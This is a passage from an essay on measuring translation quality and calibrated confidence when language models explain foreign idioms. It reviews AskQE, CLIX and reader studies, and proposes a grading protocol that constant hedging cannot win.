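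The dataset has thousands of passages, all made by combining just 163 original sentence sets, 20 of them in French. It covers only translation out of English, and all the judges were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. A stronger judge might do better, but a developer would need bilingual speakers to confirm that.

The bias towards literal translation is a particular problem when the same metric is used for both reward and evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues reported an average of five measures, two of which were the reward models' own scores. One of these models, CometKiwi, was not among the systems that consistently rated idiomatic translations higher. If training had raised the two reward models' scores by 20 points each and left the other measures unchanged, the average would have risen by 8 points. Li and colleagues also used COMET and language model judges for both reward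 and evaluation, although they added a small comparison by native speakers. A developer who can't afford a panel should at least use a metric that played no part in the reward, and report each measure separately.

### Translating back and asking questions

Back-translation can test answers without a French speaker, but bad literal translations can pass the test, just as they can earn a high reward when back-translation is used in training. "He put down a rabbit for Claire" easily translates back to *il a posé un lapin à Claire*, although an English reader would misunderstand it.

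Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, compare answers to questions rather than whole sentences. Their method is meant for people who can read the original text but not the translation:

1. A language model lists facts from the original sentence, and another writes questions about them.
2. The second model answers the questions using the original sentence.
3. Google Translate translates the translation back into the original language, and the model answers the same questions using the result.
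4. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers.

If a translated medical instruction leaves out a dose, the answers to "How much should the patient take?" will differ, and the reader can see what went wrong.

On biomedical texts translated from English into five languages, AskQE's decisions to accept or reject a translation matched those based on professional annotations 75.8% of the time. Comparing the source sentence directly with its back-translation reached 68.9%, and the other metrics reached 59.6–63.8%. AskQE's result depended on how it compared answers. The version whose scores correlated best with human ratings (0.265) matched only 63.8% of the annotation-based decisions. Average answer overlap was also only slightly higher for translations without a significant error (0.74) than for those with a critical one (0.69).

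The method assumes, as Ki and colleagues state, that back-translation is unlikely to hide an error and will at worst add a new one. This assumption is reasonable for a missing dose but not for an idiom. Suppose the original is *il a posé un lapin à Claire, qui a dîné seule*, and the program asks in French what he did to Claire and how she dined. The answers from the original are *posé un lapin* and *seule* ("alone").

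| English translation | Likely back-translation | Answers that match |
|---|---|---|
| "He put down a rabbit for Claire, who dined alone." | *Il a posé un lapin à Claire, qui a dîné seule.* | 2 of 2 |
| "He stood Claire up, and she dined alone." | *Il a fait faux bond à Claire, et elle a dîné seule.* | 1 of 2 |

*Faire faux bond* also means to let someone down by not turning up, so the second translation is correct. But it shares no words with *poser un lapin*, and a comparison based on word overlap would give it half the score of the literal translation. A comparison based on meaning might score it higher but wouldn't lower the score of the literal translation, whose answers are identical to the original ones.

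An overseer who reads only English couldn't read the questions and answers either. A second system could instead translate the French into English, and the program could compare answers from the two English versions. If both systems translate the idiom literally, the answers will match again.

A better question, such as "Did he and Claire have dinner together?", is one that readers can answer only if the translation conveys the idiom's meaning. Someone who reads "he stood Claire up" will say no, while someone who reads a literal translation about a rabbit will have to guess. A French speaker would have to write the questions and answers, but not a translation.

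### Scoring explanations of idioms

The metrics above were built for translations, but Christiano wanted explanations. *CLIX* (Gluck, von der Wense and Pacheco, 2025) tested models on explaining English idioms in Spanish and German, and scored the results automatically and by hand. The main test set had 200 idioms, each with an explanation that native speakers had checked and corrected.

The automatic score measures how similar a model's explanation is in meaning to the English reference explanation. It compares embeddings, so the wording and even the language can differ. The human score uses five levels:

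- 5: captures the meaning perfectly
- 4: conveys nearly all of the meaning
- 3: fits the general context in which people use the idiom, but gets the meaning wrong
- 2: takes the idiom literally
- 1: is completely wrong

For *poser un lapin*, "to put down a rabbit" would get a 2, and "to invite someone to dinner" might get a 3.

The best system used GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain each idiom in English and then translate the explanation. Two native Spanish speakers rated its Spanish explanations 4.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average, or about 94 on a scale from 0 to 100, but their average similarity score was 72 out of 100. The similarity score can understate accuracy because a good explanation can score low if it is longer than the reference or adds an example.

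The score can also be too high. Gluck and colleagues had the model translate each idiom without explaining it. In Spanish, these translations had an average similarity of 45.8 to the reference explanations, higher than the scores of smaller models trained to write explanations. Yet annotators judged 42% of the Spanish translations and 48.5% of the German ones to be unnatural. More than a third of these poor translations scored above 40, a threshold the researchers had set a little below the average. They suspect that for idioms, the embeddings capture similarity between words better than similarity in meaning.

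The human scores also have limits. The two annotators agreed only moderately about accuracy (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only one of them seemed to mark down explanations that gave the literal meaning before the figurative one. An explanation of *poser un lapin* that began with the rabbit could lose points in the same way, although the literal meaning may help a reader remember the idiom. The annotation guidelines should cover such cases. CLIX also didn't test confidence, so its scores can't show whether a model was less confident in its inaccurate explanations.

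### What can be learned about confidence without labels

A developer without graded answers can still catch some overconfidence by looking for contradictions. Suppose the model answers each question twice, with an average confidence of 90%, and the two answers contradict each other for half of the questions. At most one answer in each contradictory pair can be right. If d is the share of pairs that contradict, then

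accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

With d = 0.5, accuracy is at most 75%, so the developer can tell that the model is overconfident by at least 15 points without knowing which answers are wrong.

The same reasoning applies to confidence in different meanings. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to *poser un lapin* meaning "to stand someone up" and, when asked separately, a 60% chance to it meaning "to play a trick on someone". If only one meaning can be right, the two figures should total at most 100%. They total 130%, so they are too high by at least 15 points on average. Both checks require questions with a single right answer, because an ambiguous phrase can have two correct readings.

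A developer can also test a model's confidence by adding context. Suppose a model explains an idiom in each of 100 randomly chosen sentences and is 70% sure on average. The developer then shows it the rest of each paragraph and asks how sure it now is of the same explanations. The number of correct explanations hasn't changed, so if the average rises to 85%, at least one of the two averages is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as Claire's name, should barely change the model's confidence.

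Failing one of these checks shows that something is wrong, but a model can pass them all even if its confidence is wrong. For example, a model that answers "to put down a rabbit" with 95% confidence, whatever the context, passes because it never contradicts itself. It would also get a high cMFG, which compares confidence with self-consistency, and a high peer prediction score if other models made the same mistake. None of the checks can detect underconfidence either, because a model that is consistent and 60% sure might be right 60% or 100% of the time. The checks also become less informative if the developer uses them as rewards, because the model can learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate.

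### What a small graded sample adds

To find out whether 80% confidence really means 80%, somebody has to grade some answers. Suppose a panel grades 200 answers that the model gave with 80% confidence and finds that 140 of them, or 70%, are right. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

and the 95% interval is about twice that on either side, or ±6 points. The true accuracy is therefore probably between 64% and 76%, which is enough to conclude that the model is overconfident.

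| Answers graded | 95% interval if 70% are right |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57–83% |
| 200 | 64–76% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% |

With 50 answers, the interval includes 80%, so the same result could be due to chance. If three people each spend four minutes grading every answer, 200 answers take 40 hours of work. That is feasible for French, and much less work than having people grade answers throughout training.

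The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If the 200 answers cover only 20 idioms, with ten passages for each, the model may get all ten passages for an idiom right or all ten wrong. In the worst case, the sample is only as informative as 20 independent answers, and the interval widens to ±20 points. Grading one answer for each of 200 idioms is better. The idioms should also be a random sample of the ones the model will face, because a result for common idioms is weak evidence about rare ones.

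Splitting a small sample into confidence bands can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a developer divides 200 answers equally among ten bands, each band has 20 answers, and chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average gap of about 7 points between stated confidence and accuracy. A developer with a small sample should therefore use two or three wide bands and compare the result with the gap expected from a perfectly calibrated model on a sample of the same size.

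### Whether readers make better decisions

A reader may misuse an explanation even when it is correct and its confidence is well calibrated. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Some translations contained errors. One rendered *pisé letras* ("I stepped on letters") as "write letters", which pointed to the picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the one of a floor covered in writing.

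Visitors who spoke Spanish well noticed the errors, but those who knew no Spanish missed even awkward English that other English speakers had spotted in an earlier check. Misleading errors made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but did not significantly affect their confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to assess them, not because they were sure the translations were correct.

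Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested ways to help people judge translations into a language they barely know. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbor or needed a bilingual reviewer. Half of the 20 translations were safe. Participants first decided without help, then decided again after seeing one of four kinds of feedback.

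| Feedback | Final decisions that were right | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible errors highlighted | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers, from AskQE | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every type of assistance except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The written assessments misled people most often, yet participants rated them as helpful as the table of questions and answers. A developer who relied on these ratings would miss this difference. Participants were generally better at recognizing good translations than bad ones.

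These results are only indirect evidence about hedges. The highlights marked doubtful words in Spanish, which the participants couldn't read. An English hedge such as "I am not sure about this meaning" would be much easier to use. The study measured the participants' own confidence and didn't show them any confidence stated by the translation system. Back-translation might also do worse with idioms. The closest evidence on hedges is the small LACIE test, in which training a model to convey its confidence roughly halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted.

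A test of usefulness can also reward excessive hedging. If nine in ten translations were bad, a model that attached a warning to everything would lead readers to the right decision 90% of the time. Using equal numbers of good and bad translations, as Ki and colleagues did, reduces this to 50%. The developer should also report separately how often readers accept good translations and how often they reject bad ones.

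Another control is to shuffle the hedges. One group of readers sees each explanation with its original confidence level, and another sees the same explanations with the levels randomly reassigned. If both groups decide equally well, the hedges aren't helping. A model that attaches "possibly" to every explanation can't pass this test, because shuffling identical hedges changes nothing.

### A protocol that constant hedging cannot win

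A developer could combine these tests as follows, using a language such as French that the model didn't see during the training under test:

1. Choose at least 200 idioms at random and find a recent passage for each. Include some passages that use the words literally.
2. Have the model give its most specific explanation of each phrase and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Count a refusal as a wrong answer.
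3. Hide the confidence and have three bilingual speakers grade each explanation. They should have played no part in training or in choosing the model.
4. Compare stated confidence with accuracy, and calculate the AUROC to see whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones.
5. Give the explanations to people who don't know French and ask them questions about the passages that depend on the idiom.
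6. Have other readers decide which explanations to use and which to send to a French speaker, with the real and the shuffled confidence levels.
7. Run the checks for contradictions and added context on a much larger set of ungraded questions.

The developer should report the results separately instead of adding them into one score. The table shows why, with invented results for four models. Each question in step 5 has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

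| What the model does | Explanations graded right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC | Readers' answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "It is a French expression", 99% sure | 100% | 1 point | Undefined | 25% |
| Explains the idiom, always 60% sure | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 | 60% |
| Explains the idiom, always 99% sure | 60% | 39 points | 0.50 | 60% |
| Explains the idiom, surer when it has better evidence | 60% | 3 points | 0.80 | 60% |

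The model that is always 60% sure would score higher than the one whose confidence follows its evidence, both on calibration alone and on an average of accuracy and calibration.

For whale calls, a developer could run only the checks in step 7, because nobody understands the calls well enough to grade explanations of them or write questions about them. The report on such a model should leave the accuracy and calibration columns blank, because a judge's score there would look like a measurement even though nobody could know how often the judge was right.
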